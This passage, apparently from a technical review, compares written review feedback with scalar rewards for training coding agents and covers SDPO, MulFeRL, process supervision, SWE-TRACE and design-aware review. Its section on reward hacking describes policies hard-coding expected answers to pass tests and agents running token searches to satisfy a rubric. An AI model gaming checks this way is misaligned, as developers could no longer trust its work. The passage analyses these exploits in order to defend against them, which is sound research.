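The best-known measurement for code comes from SDPO, a method that re-scores the policy's attempts with feedback in the prompt. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 131 contest problems in LiveCodeBench v6. The feedback combined a test runner's output with the policy's own correct solutions. The baseline, an improved version of GRPO, received only the test results as rewards.

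After 80 training steps, SDPO solved 48.8 per cent of the problems and GRPO solved 41.2 per cent. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter of the generations. It probably reduced compute by almost the same proportion, because re-scoring adds little.

An ablation separates the contribution of the messages from that of the correct solutions. The base model scored 27.9 per cent.

| What the teacher saw | Student's score after 60 steps |
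|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| The policy's own correct solution | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |

The correct solutions contain no outside knowledge, since GRPO also generates and rewards them. Adding the error output raised the score by another 5.7 points. With the error output alone, the score was no higher than GRPO's final score, although the runs differed in length. Written feedback therefore seems to have helped here mainly when added to correct solutions.

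SDPO also needed fewer attempts to solve a single hard problem. On questions where the base model had less than a 3 per cent chance of finding a solution in 64 tries, SDPO matched the discovery rate of repeated sampling with about a third of the attempts. The goal in this setting is to solve that one problem, so transfer to others doesn't matter.

DistIL, which changes SDPO's loss and gives earlier tokens credit for later effects, solved 48.2 per cent of problems on average, compared with 46.7 for SDPO and 40.5 for GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues used execution logs as feedback and the same benchmark, base model and training settings as SDPO. They also kept SDPO's split between training tests and evaluation tests, which matters a great deal.

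The DistIL experiment with 738 very hard mathematics problems illustrates an extreme case of the one-bit argument. GRPO did not change a 4-billion-parameter model's scores, because it had no successes to reinforce. DistIL raised the average on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 50.3 to 55.3 per cent. However, DistIL had the reference solutions, so the two methods differed in how much information they received as well as in how they used it.

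### Critiques from larger models

Song and colleagues' methods, RLTF-SD and RLTF-FM, used critiques written by Qwen3-235B and produced much larger gains on puzzles. The table adds to the results already described for lying puzzles and MATH500. The LitBench and WritingBench rows give creative writing scores from 1 to 10, and the other rows give the percentage of first attempts that were correct.

| Test | GRPO, one attempt | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
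|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest Path puzzles | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024, after training on DeepMath | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| LitBench | 6.83 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.92 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains were largest where the training and test tasks were similar. On the mathematics tests, which came from different collections than the training problems, the gains ranged from about two to eight points.

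When Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the answer was correct, RLTF-SD did worse on both the lying puzzles and MATH500. The training method was the same, so the content of the critiques must have helped.

The content of the critiques came from a much larger model, which may have been able to solve many of the tasks itself. The main comparison doesn't include training the learner on the larger model's own answers. The number of rollouts also doesn't account for the compute used by the critic or by the extra attempts that follow its critiques. These results show that the critiques contained useful information, but they provide less evidence about whether critiques are the most efficient way to obtain it.

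### Critiques only where every attempt fails

*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the one-bit argument more selectively, requesting a critique only when all eight attempts at a problem fail. If some attempts succeed, ordinary GRPO can already compare them with the failures.

After a failed group, GPT-4o summarises the main fault and suggests steps to fix it. The policy then makes eight more attempts with this feedback inserted into its reasoning, and a second round follows if those also fail. If the new group is mixed, GRPO trains on it. If every new attempt succeeds, GRPO again has nothing to compare, so MulFeRL compares the successes with the earlier failures:

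```
s(y)  =  average over tokens of  log [ π_θ( token ) / π_ref( token ) ]

loss  =  − log σ( τ · [ s(successful attempt) − s(failed attempt) − γ ] )
```

Here π_ref is a reference policy, σ is the logistic function, τ sets the steepness of the loss and γ is an optional margin. Each attempt keeps the context in which the policy wrote it. Training lowers the loss by making successful attempts more probable relative to failed ones.

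Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models on 4,000 mathematics problems, then tested them without feedback on five mathematics benchmarks and three benchmarks of science and general reasoning. The table gives the average over all eight benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote the critiques for every feedback-based method listed.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 50.3% |
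| GRPO | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| SDPO | 38.8% | 61.5% |
| RLTF-FM | 39.1% | 62.8% |
| Critique-GRPO | 42.8% | 63.7% |
| MulFeRL | 46.3% | 68.4% |

MulFeRL beat GRPO by about seven points on both models. SDPO and RLTF-FM stayed within two points of GRPO, although their own papers report large leads. Critique-GRPO, which has the policy refine its answers using critiques, fell in between. The value of a critique apparently depends heavily on the task and on how the method uses it.

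MulFeRL allows up to 24 attempts at a hard problem, compared with eight under GRPO, so extra sampling might explain part of the gain. When Li and colleagues removed the extra rounds, the 7B model's score on MATH500 fell from 78.7 to 70.8 per cent. But this removed both the feedback and the extra attempts, so the drop doesn't show how much each contributed.

The Qwen3 policy's gain over GRPO depended on the critic. With critiques from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the policy averaged 61.3 per cent, practically the same as with GRPO. With critiques from a frozen copy of its own starting model, it averaged 65.6 per cent, and with GPT-4o's, 68.4 per cent. Extra attempts guided by weak critiques therefore added almost nothing, while critiques from the policy's own starting model produced more than half of the gain that GPT-4o's did.

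MulFeRL used more GPU hours than the reinforcement learning baselines, especially early in training, when most groups failed. Li and colleagues note that it can reach a strong score in fewer training steps, so stopping early could save some of those hours. The method may therefore be more efficient per step but less efficient per unit of computing.

### What happens on new problems

The comparison between SDPO and GRPO on LiveCodeBench used the same 131 problems for training and final evaluation. Training used only half of each problem's tests, while the evaluation used all of them. A model could therefore score well by learning to solve those particular problems.

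Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, split the problems in half and trained on only one half. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps on three models, with four random seeds each, and otherwise followed the original setup. The table shows the change in the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
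|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's large gains on the training problems did not carry over to new ones. On Olmo, it finished 13.1 points behind GRPO.

SDPO still gained between 16.7 and 18.4 points on tests withheld from the training problems, so the models had learned more than how to pass particular tests. The policy seems to have learned correct solutions to the training problems without improving at programming in general. It also produced fewer distinct solutions per problem than GRPO, which fits this explanation.

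SDPO's speed advantage was temporary on the two Qwen models. SDPO was ahead on the training problems after 80 steps, where the original comparison ended, but GRPO overtook it after about 160. By step 200, GRPO had solved 50.9 per cent of the training problems with Qwen3-8B, and SDPO had solved 48.9 per cent. On Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems.

GRPO's gains were also mostly limited to the training problems. The published figures imply that it raised Qwen3-8B's score by about 25 points on those problems, compared with 3.7 on new ones. The training set was half of LiveCodeBench v6, only about 65 problems, which a model can easily overfit. The replication doesn't rule out that SDPO would generalise better from thousands of varied tasks.

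Hübotter and colleagues did hold out questions for science and tool use, so those results give a more balanced picture. In their published scores, Qwen3-8B averages 72.0 per cent with SDPO and 70.4 with GRPO across four sciences and one set of tool-use tasks. Adhinarta and colleagues obtained 66.1 with SDPO and 67.0 with GRPO. They confirmed that SDPO learned faster at first in biology, chemistry and physics, so its early advantage can extend to new questions of the same kind. But the teacher in these experiments saw the policy's own correct answers and no written critiques, so the results support self-distillation more than they support written feedback.

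The methods differed more when models were tested outside the subject they were trained on. After training on any one science, SDPO lowered the average score in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while GRPO raised it slightly. After training on tool use, the pattern reversed: SDPO raised the average by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1. Hübotter and colleagues had found no particular problem with forgetting after training on code. SDPO averaged 42.4 per cent on four tests of other abilities and GRPO 41.8, both a little below the base model's 43.5.

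### A precise signal in the wrong direction

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two methods change the model. They estimated the update that would raise rewards on new coding problems and measured its cosine similarity to each method's training update. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions, and a negative value means a small step along the training update would lower those rewards.

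On Qwen3-8B, the similarity was +0.121 for GRPO and −0.167 for SDPO. GRPO was also better aligned on the other two models, although the difference on Qwen3-14B was well within the margin of error. SDPO's updates were nearly identical across seeds, while GRPO's were noisy.

Detailed feedback reduced the noise, as the one-bit argument predicts, but the policy seems to have learned the details of the training problems instead of getting better at new ones. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a stable update is useful only if it improves the policy on tasks it hasn't seen. The measurements cover only the start of training, so they can't show what happens later.

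In a further experiment, Adhinarta and colleagues tested whether a teacher uses the information it receives. In On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), the teacher receives a reference solution to a mathematics problem. In the original version, the teacher also reasons at length before answering, while the student answers directly. The researchers gave some teachers the solution to a different problem and others no solution.

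With Qwen3-8B and reasoning switched on for the test, the students averaged 65.0 per cent with the right solution, 65.1 with a wrong one and 65.3 with none, compared with 63.1 for the base model. The solutions made no measurable difference, so something else must have caused the small gain.

The MulFeRL results support the same conclusion about SDPO. Li and colleagues also tested on new problems, where SDPO scored at most a fraction of a point higher than GRPO. MulFeRL did much better, so the evidence does not count against written feedback in general. MulFeRL uses the critique to obtain better attempts and a verifier to determine what to reinforce, whereas SDPO trains directly on the teacher's predictions.

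### Who wrote the feedback

The table sets out the main comparisons with scalar-reward training. In each case, the baseline was GRPO.

| Study | Who or what wrote the feedback | What GRPO received | Were the test problems new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hübotter and colleagues, coding | Test runner, with the policy's own correct solutions | Test results | No |
| Agrawal and colleagues, coding | Test runner | Test results | Probably not, as they followed SDPO's test setup |
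| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | Scores for correctness or writing quality | Separate collections for mathematics; similar tasks for puzzles |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | Correctness of the answer | Yes |
| Adhinarta and colleagues, coding | Test runner, with the policy's own correct solutions | Test results | Yes |

None of these experiments used comments by human code reviewers. In the only one that clearly tested new coding problems, the method with written feedback did worse. Text2Grad beat scalar rewards on short Python problems, but its critiques came from GPT-4o. ILF used human comments on code, but it was compared with training on demonstrations, not with reinforcement learning. CAFT was compared with corrected actions.

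A direct test would need pull requests on which the same reviewer gave both a verdict and a comment. One copy of a policy would learn from the verdicts as scalar rewards, another from the comments, and a third from comments shuffled between patches. The developers would then compare the copies' first attempts in repositories that none of them had seen. They would need to report reviewer hours and computing costs as well as rollouts, because a reviewer may need only seconds more to write a short comment than to give a verdict.

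### When the reward is already detailed

Some programming tasks have a natural score with many possible values. KernelBench, for example, measures how much faster a model's kernels (small programs for graphics processors) run than standard versions. A correct but slow kernel and a very fast one receive different rewards, so the one-bit limit does not apply.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) tested whether to use a model's attempts at new tasks for training at all. The experiment compared two uses of 320 attempts across five new tasks by a 120-billion-parameter model already trained on other kernels: 64 independent tries per task, or a few GRPO updates.

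Independent sampling did far better than training. A single attempt produced a correct kernel that ran faster than the standard version 53.3 per cent of the time, and the best of 16 attempts did so 99.9 per cent of the time. The best checkpoint from training reached 30.6 per cent. Barnes attributes training's weaker result to the updates, which made the model repeat mediocre early successes instead of exploring rarer, faster designs.

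The size of the gap is uncertain because the comparison covered only five tasks and training lasted at most five steps. It is also odd that the selected checkpoint scored so far below a single untrained attempt, since the selection procedure could return the untrained model if no update helped. The two figures may not be directly comparable. Still, the experiment suggests a baseline for any claim about sample efficiency on a particular task, which is to make the same number of attempts without training and pick the best by measurement. Written feedback has to beat both this baseline and GRPO.

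### Where each signal has the better case

Scalar rewards are the better choice when the policy already succeeds fairly often, the grader measures what the developers want, and rollouts take little compute. Most groups of rollouts then contain both successes and failures, and no critic is needed to explain the difference. Scalar rewards have an even stronger advantage in long training runs and for policies that must handle unfamiliar problems, given how SDPO and GRPO compared on new code.

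Written feedback has the advantage over a scalar reward when the policy almost never succeeds but can improve an attempt after reading a critique. If the policy cannot use the critique, the added text does not help, as happened with the weakest critic in the MulFeRL experiments. The advantage is also clearer when developers want to solve one difficult problem than when they want a model that programs better in general.

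For the payment client, comparing sample counts makes little sense while tests are the only grader, because both designs get the same reward from the tests. The comparison becomes meaningful only if the developers turn the comment into a rubric, so that a scalar reward can also be higher for the helper.

The two signals can also be combined, as in MulFeRL. Suppose a policy makes eight attempts at each of 1,000 tasks and succeeds 5 per cent of the time. Commenting on every attempt would take 8,000 comments, or about 1,330 hours at ten minutes each. Writing one comment for each task on which all eight attempts failed would take about 660 comments and 110 hours, or about 170 comments and 28 hours if the success rate were 20 per cent. A human reviewer would have to read several patches before writing each of these comments, so ten minutes may be too little.

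## Comments on design choices as process supervision

A reviewer's comment can express a preference between two designs that both pass their tests. Chen and colleagues call the learning signal in ILF "process-based", a term from research on mathematical reasoning. Whether the term fits a comment on a design choice depends on whether "process" means the decisions visible in the finished code or the steps the agent took to write it.

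### Right answers from wrong steps

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, while process supervision gives feedback on the steps or decisions that led to it. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4. Outcome supervision rewards the solution because the answer is correct, but process supervision penalizes the crossing-out, which gives wrong answers for other fractions, such as 2/3 for 26/63.

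In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used school-level word problems to compare feedback on final answers with feedback on individual steps. Both led to about the same number of correct answers, but models trained only on final answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps of solutions to harder problems. A reward model trained on those labels was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

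A written solution in mathematics includes its steps, so a grader also sees the process, or at least the part that the model wrote down. A patch, by contrast, contains only the agent's final code. The files the agent opened, the searches it skipped and the versions it deleted are in the log of the run, which a code reviewer doesn't normally read.

### Three comments on the payment client

The reviewer's objection to the retry loop resembles the objection to crossing out the sixes. All the tests pass, but the reviewer faults the decision to write a second loop because a later bug fix may miss one of the copies. The reviewer objects before knowing whether that harm will occur, and it might come in a year or never.

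But the reviewer saw only the patch. An agent that found `retry_with_backoff` and ignored it would get the same comment as one that never looked for it, if both submitted the same loop. In that respect, the comment is about the product. It says that the patch duplicates existing code.

Two other comments help separate these senses of "process". One is about the version of the client that hides declined cards, and the other is by someone who has read the agent's log.

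| Comment | What the reviewer must read | Could a test of the code's behaviour replace it? | Would it change if the agent had reached the same patch by another route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This loop duplicates `retry_with_backoff`." | The patch and the repository | No | No |
| "The client reports a declined card as a successful charge." | The patch, or the result of running it | Yes | No |
| "The agent wrote a retry loop without searching the repository for one." | The log | No | Yes |

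The comment on the declined card is outcome supervision, not process supervision, even though it is written as a sentence. It may help the policy more than a failed test would, because it explains the failure.

The comment on the failure to search for a helper is process supervision in the strict sense, because it would be fair even if the repository had no helper and the loop were the best available design.

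The comment on the duplicated helper gives feedback on a decision, but not on the steps that led to it. It counts as process supervision only in the broader sense that the reviewer judges a choice by its reasons, before its consequences are known. The comment still covers something the tests don't measure. It is also partly a forecast, which can be wrong. If the maintainers are about to delete the helper, for example, a separate loop may be the better choice. Reviewers disagree about design, so a single comment may reflect only one person's view.

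A developer can use the comment on the duplicated helper to train the policy to write different code, but to change how the agent works, they must first find the step that led to the duplication.

### How much of review concerns design

The Linux kernel is a useful place to measure this because its developers review patches on public mailing lists. Lin, Mukherjee and colleagues (*Learning From Developers*, 2026) hand-sorted 220 replies from the memory-management list, 20 chosen at random from each year from 2015 to 2025.

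| Main subject of the reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Design, including logic, trade-offs and corner cases | 40.0% |
| Other, such as signatures, missing recipients and casual remarks | 32.7% |
| Style, conventions and documentation | 11.8% |
| Security and bugs | 8.2% |
| Output of automatic tools | 7.3% |

Design accounts for two thirds of the emails that remain after excluding tool output and "other" replies. However, the category is broad, and a narrower definition would probably give a lower share. One of the paper's examples of design feedback is that a certain memory-ordering function works only with some atomic operations, which is closer to a correctness error than a choice between sound designs. Each email also has only one label, for its main subject.

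*Benchmarking and Enhancing Design-Aware Code Review in the Linux Kernel* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on the same mailing list. It counted a design trade-off only where reviewers had several plausible options and had to weigh technical considerations or the project's constraints. Three language models labelled 600 discussion threads, with substantial agreement, and about 60 per cent of the threads contained at least one trade-off. This is higher than the earlier 40 per cent partly because a thread contains many emails and needs only one trade-off to count.

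Haider and Zimmermann began with 19,450 inline comments from 3,177 pull requests containing agents' code. Besides the large shares for logic and for simplification, they found that 11.4 per cent of comments were about documentation, 10.3 per cent about style, 10 per cent about undoing changes and 2.9 per cent about security. None of their twelve themes is called design. Their keyword list puts "helper" under core implementation, "redundant" under restructuring and "config" under build and configuration, so the payment comment could fall under any of the three. Design's share is 14 per cent if only restructuring counts as design and 52.5 per cent if core implementation counts too, but the larger figure includes many comments about ordinary bugs.

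*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often comments on agents' pull requests name existing code that the pull request didn't touch, which is closer to the case of the duplicated helper. A program checked the names in 92,042 comments against each repository as it stood before the change, and found that 6.5 per cent of the comments named such code. The study excluded comments by bots.

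The true share of comments that refer to existing code is probably higher, because the program misses many references, such as "Don't we have something for this?", which doesn't name any code. But a comment that names existing code doesn't always mean that the agent duplicated it. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer suggests that a documentation page should highlight a different function. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories, so reviewers don't seem to make such comments only to agents.

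### Tracing a comment to the step that caused the flaw

A comment on a finished patch is attached to lines of code. To use it as feedback on the agent's steps, a developer can locate those lines in the final patch, find the edit that wrote them, and then look for the earlier choice behind that edit. Suppose the log of the payment task has six steps:

| Step | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the payment client and read `charge` |
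| 2 | Opened the tests to see how they simulate a dropped connection |
| 3 | Wrote a plan to add a loop with exponential backoff |
| 4 | Edited `charge` and wrote the loop |
| 5 | Added `timeout=30` so that a stalled request could not hold up the retries |
| 6 | Ran the tests, which passed, and submitted the patch |

The first part of the comment is attached to the loop. Replaying the agent's edits in order shows that it wrote those lines in step 4. But step 4 only carried out the plan from step 3, which the agent made without checking whether the repository already had retry code. Step 3 is therefore the most likely cause.

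The developer can test this by running the agent again from that point. In one set of runs, the agent keeps its original plan and continues from step 4. In the other, a search for "retry" replaces the plan, and the agent continues from the search results. Suppose that none of eight runs with the original plan calls the helper, while six of eight runs with the search do:

```
effect of searching at step 3  =  6/8 − 0/8  =  0.75
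```

Training could then make the search more likely and the premature plan less likely at step 3, while leaving steps 1 and 2 alone because they were sensible. If GRPO had only a low score for the whole run, it would make all six steps less likely.

The agent wrote the timeout in step 5, and it might have found the setting by reading `common/config.py`. But if nothing in the repository records that operations staff change timeouts between releases, no search could have revealed the reviewer's reason. It would be fair to assign the comment about the timeout to the edit in step 5, but not to fault the agent for not knowing the reason.

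Omissions are harder to assign to a step than edits. The agent could have searched at any point before step 4, so the choice of step 3 is partly a convention. The plan in the log may also be a poor guide to what determined the agent's next action, which is why the reruns matter. Sixteen runs per comment would take too much compute for a large training set, but a developer could use them on a small sample to check a method that takes less, such as having a model read the comment alongside the log and name the responsible step.

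The result could also show where to place a turn-local reminder in OPRD, which here would be step 3.

### SWE-TRACE: scoring how an agent works

*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds rewards from rubrics about an agent's conduct as well as its code. For each issue, a language model writes the rubric without using human review comments. The criteria cover which files or functions the agent should find, what kind of edit it should make, whether it avoids repeating useless checks, and how many steps it should need.

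The abstract describes feedback on intermediate steps, but the reinforcement learning reward is a single score for the finished run. With *q*ₖ as the degree to which the run meets criterion *k*, and *w*ₖ as the criterion's weight, the reward is:

```
s  =  Σ_k  w_k · q_k                      (between 0 and 1)

reward  =  (1 − γ) · s         if the tests fail
           γ + (1 − γ) · s     if the tests pass,     with  1/2 < γ < 1
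```

The constant γ keeps the reward for every passing run above the reward for any failing one. With γ = 0.6, the reward is at most 0.4 for a failing run and at least 0.6 for a passing one. If the payment patch with the loop had a rubric score of 0.5 and a patch that called the helper had 0.9, their rewards would be 0.80 and 0.96.

The criteria concern the process, but GRPO applies this score to the whole run. Like a test result, the score doesn't identify which steps raised or lowered it.

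The system does score single steps in two other places. Before reinforcement learning, teacher models propose several actions at each step, and a scoring program with access to the hidden tests and the target repair keeps the best one. Supervised fine-tuning then uses the resulting runs. After training, the rubric model scores possible next actions while the agent works on a new issue, so the agent can drop weak ones before carrying them out.

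The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by two Qwen3 models as Han and colleagues added these parts.

| Training or method | 4B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary successful runs | 33.6% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuning on runs chosen step by step | 37.8% | 59.2% |
| Then GRPO with test results only | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| Then GRPO with test results and rubric scores | 38.9% | 63.5% |
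| The same, with the rubric model also choosing actions | 40.7% | 71.2% |

Adding the rubric to the reward raised the scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points compared with tests alone, or about 12 to 14 tasks out of 500. These gains are modest, and each figure has a standard error of about two points. On the smaller model, GRPO with test results alone scored below the fine-tuned model it started from, and the rubric reward scored only 1.1 points above that starting model. The rubric reward also cut the tokens used per issue by about 10 per cent on both models, as expected from criteria that penalise wasted steps.

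Choosing actions during the run produced the larger gain, raising the 30B model from 63.5 to 71.2 per cent. Running several complete attempts in parallel reached 69.9 per cent but needed about three times as many executions in the test environment. This is good evidence that judgements of single steps can help an agent, although here they guided its work and did not change its weights.

All these scores count passing tests, so they don't show whether the patches were better designed. This kind of rubric could include the earlier criterion about searching for existing helpers, because the judge receives the agent's whole run.

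### Recovering the reasons from past reviews

A single review comment often leaves out the alternatives the reviewer considered. Zhou and colleagues tried to recover them from whole discussions. Their unit is the *decision case*, which records the problem, the kind of code that causes it, the options with their advantages and drawbacks, when each option applies, and the final decision with its rationale.

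In one example, a patch must clear a large block of memory so that old data doesn't leak. Two kernel functions do this correctly, but one is faster and the other pauses so that other tasks can run. The better choice depends on the block's size, the processor architecture and the kernel's configuration. An earlier discussion of different code, about clearing several pages at once, had raised the same conflict between speed and responsiveness.

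Such repetition is common. Zhou and colleagues found a relevant precedent for at least one decision in about 34 per cent of the threads. A model that learned from a project's past comments would therefore often have a chance to apply them.

The review system DesignLore uses precedents from old threads without training the model. It extracts decision cases from the threads and sorts them by the code situations that prompted them. When a new patch arrives, an agent looks up similar situations and lists possible concerns. It then checks each concern against the current code and drops those whose conditions don't hold.

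DesignReviewBench, the benchmark built to evaluate DesignLore, contains 72 sets of related kernel patches with 79 known trade-offs. In each case, human reviewers had discussed at least two options, and the version that entered the kernel differed meaningfully from the original design. Two annotators checked the final cases. DesignLore's knowledge base contained only discussions that predated the benchmark patches.

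All systems in the table use the same underlying model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Precision is roughly the share of a system's findings that match a known trade-off, and recall is the share of known trade-offs it finds, with half credit for partial matches.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, a general coding agent | 0.136 | 0.236 | 0.173 |
| OpenCode with search over similar past emails | 0.183 | 0.249 | 0.211 |
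| Sashiko, a reviewer built for the kernel | 0.151 | 0.363 | 0.213 |
| DesignLore | 0.189 | 0.411 | 0.259 |

DesignLore did best, but it still missed more than half of the trade-offs. Its precision may be higher than measured, because a valid concern that no human reviewer raised counts as an error. Even so, critiques from systems like these would be a poor substitute for human design comments in training. A policy trained on all of DesignLore's findings would learn from many objections that no maintainer is known to share.

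How an agent uses the precedents also matters. When OpenCode could consult the sorted decision cases but lacked DesignLore's planning and checking steps, its F1 was only 0.192. The conditions recorded in a decision case would be just as important in training. "Call the shared helper" is a poor general rule, and adding "if it retries the same kind of error" might keep the policy from using the helper where it doesn't work.

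### The claim about reward hacking

Chen and colleagues suggest that ILF is promising partly because process-based signals have been shown to reduce reward hacking and improve reasoning steps, citing Uesato and colleagues. Uesato and colleagues' main finding concerned faulty reasoning behind correct answers to mathematics problems, so it can't establish that ILF has the same benefit for code.

ILF accepts any revision that passes the tests, including one that ignores the comment and hard-codes the expected answers. A policy trained on such revisions could learn to do the same.

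ILF plausibly leads to less reward hacking than a long run of reinforcement learning, because the refiner learns from honest human repairs and training doesn't repeatedly push the policy towards whatever passes the tests. But the second advantage comes from light optimisation, and would also apply to fine-tuning on the policy's own passing programs without any comments. The ILF experiments didn't measure reward hacking, so the claim remains a hypothesis.

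The combined filter suggested earlier for ILF, which uses both the tests and the comment, would reject hard-coded answers if the comment explained the general mistake and the judge checked for that mistake. SWE-TRACE's reward offers weaker protection against such shortcuts, because a run that exploits faulty tests still scores higher than any honest run that fails them.

Feedback on steps can also be exploited. If a rubric rewards the agent for searching before it writes code, the agent can run a quick search, ignore the results and write the same loop. A judge who checks only that the log contains a search would approve. A reviewer commenting on the finished patch would still object to the duplicated code, so a developer has good reason to use both kinds of feedback.

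### Measuring whether design has improved

The most direct measure is how often the criticised flaw recurs in repositories that the model did not see in training. The earlier check for duplicated helpers, on new tasks where a suitable helper exists, is one case of this:

```
recurrence rate  =  patches that repeat the flaw
                    ─────────────────────────────────────────
                    tasks on which the flaw could have occurred
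```

The developer should also count a flaw that the training comments never mentioned, such as unclear variable names. If that flaw becomes rarer by the same proportion as duplicated helpers, the model may have learned nothing specific from the comments on helpers.

Such tests need to be fairly large. Suppose the untrained model duplicates a helper on 30 per cent of suitable tasks and the trained one on 20 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference, a test needs about 290 tasks per model if the two models work on different tasks. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces the number needed.

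Farrag's method could provide a second measure once the model is in use. If reviewers point to existing code less often after training, the agent may be finding more of it by itself. However, the odds that a comment names outside code are about 1.35 times as high in a repository with ten times as many code files. If 6.5 per cent of comments named outside code in the smaller repository, about 8.6 per cent would in the larger one, even with the same agent. Developers should therefore compare models within the same repositories.

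Counting one flaw doesn't show whether a patch is well designed overall. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, score quality more broadly. They turn records of developers working with agents into 242 tasks from public repositories and 56 from one company's private repository. A language model scores each patch from 0 to 2 on clarity, design and fit with the repository, using criteria written for the task. Design includes avoiding duplicated logic. The judge scores each patch three times:

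```
quality passes if   the median total is at least 3 out of 6
              and   no category scores 0 in more than one trial
```

A zero means that the flaw should block the merge. The company's engineers endorsed about 99 per cent of the design criteria they checked.

On the public tasks, this standard rejected only 2.1 per cent of the patches that passed the tests. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches in their sample. The tasks and models were different, and some of the maintainers' objections were about broken code, but the gap suggests that the judge is more lenient than a maintainer. Because nearly all the patches that pass the tests also meet the standard, the pass rate has little room to show improvement, and the scores out of six would be more informative.

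The standard rejected 12.6 per cent of passing patches from the private repository, where local conventions are stricter. GPT-5.6 Terra passed the tests in 21.4 per cent of its attempts with each of two agent programs, Codex and OpenCode, but the published rates imply that under this standard the judge rejected one of 36 passing patches from Codex and ten of 36 from OpenCode.

Lu and colleagues hide the criteria from the agents, which makes it harder for an agent to tailor its code to the judge. To compare two training methods fairly, the developers would also have to hide from the judge which model wrote each patch. Human reviewers should score a sample of the same patches under the same conditions, because a shift in the model judge's scores might reflect bias in the judge.
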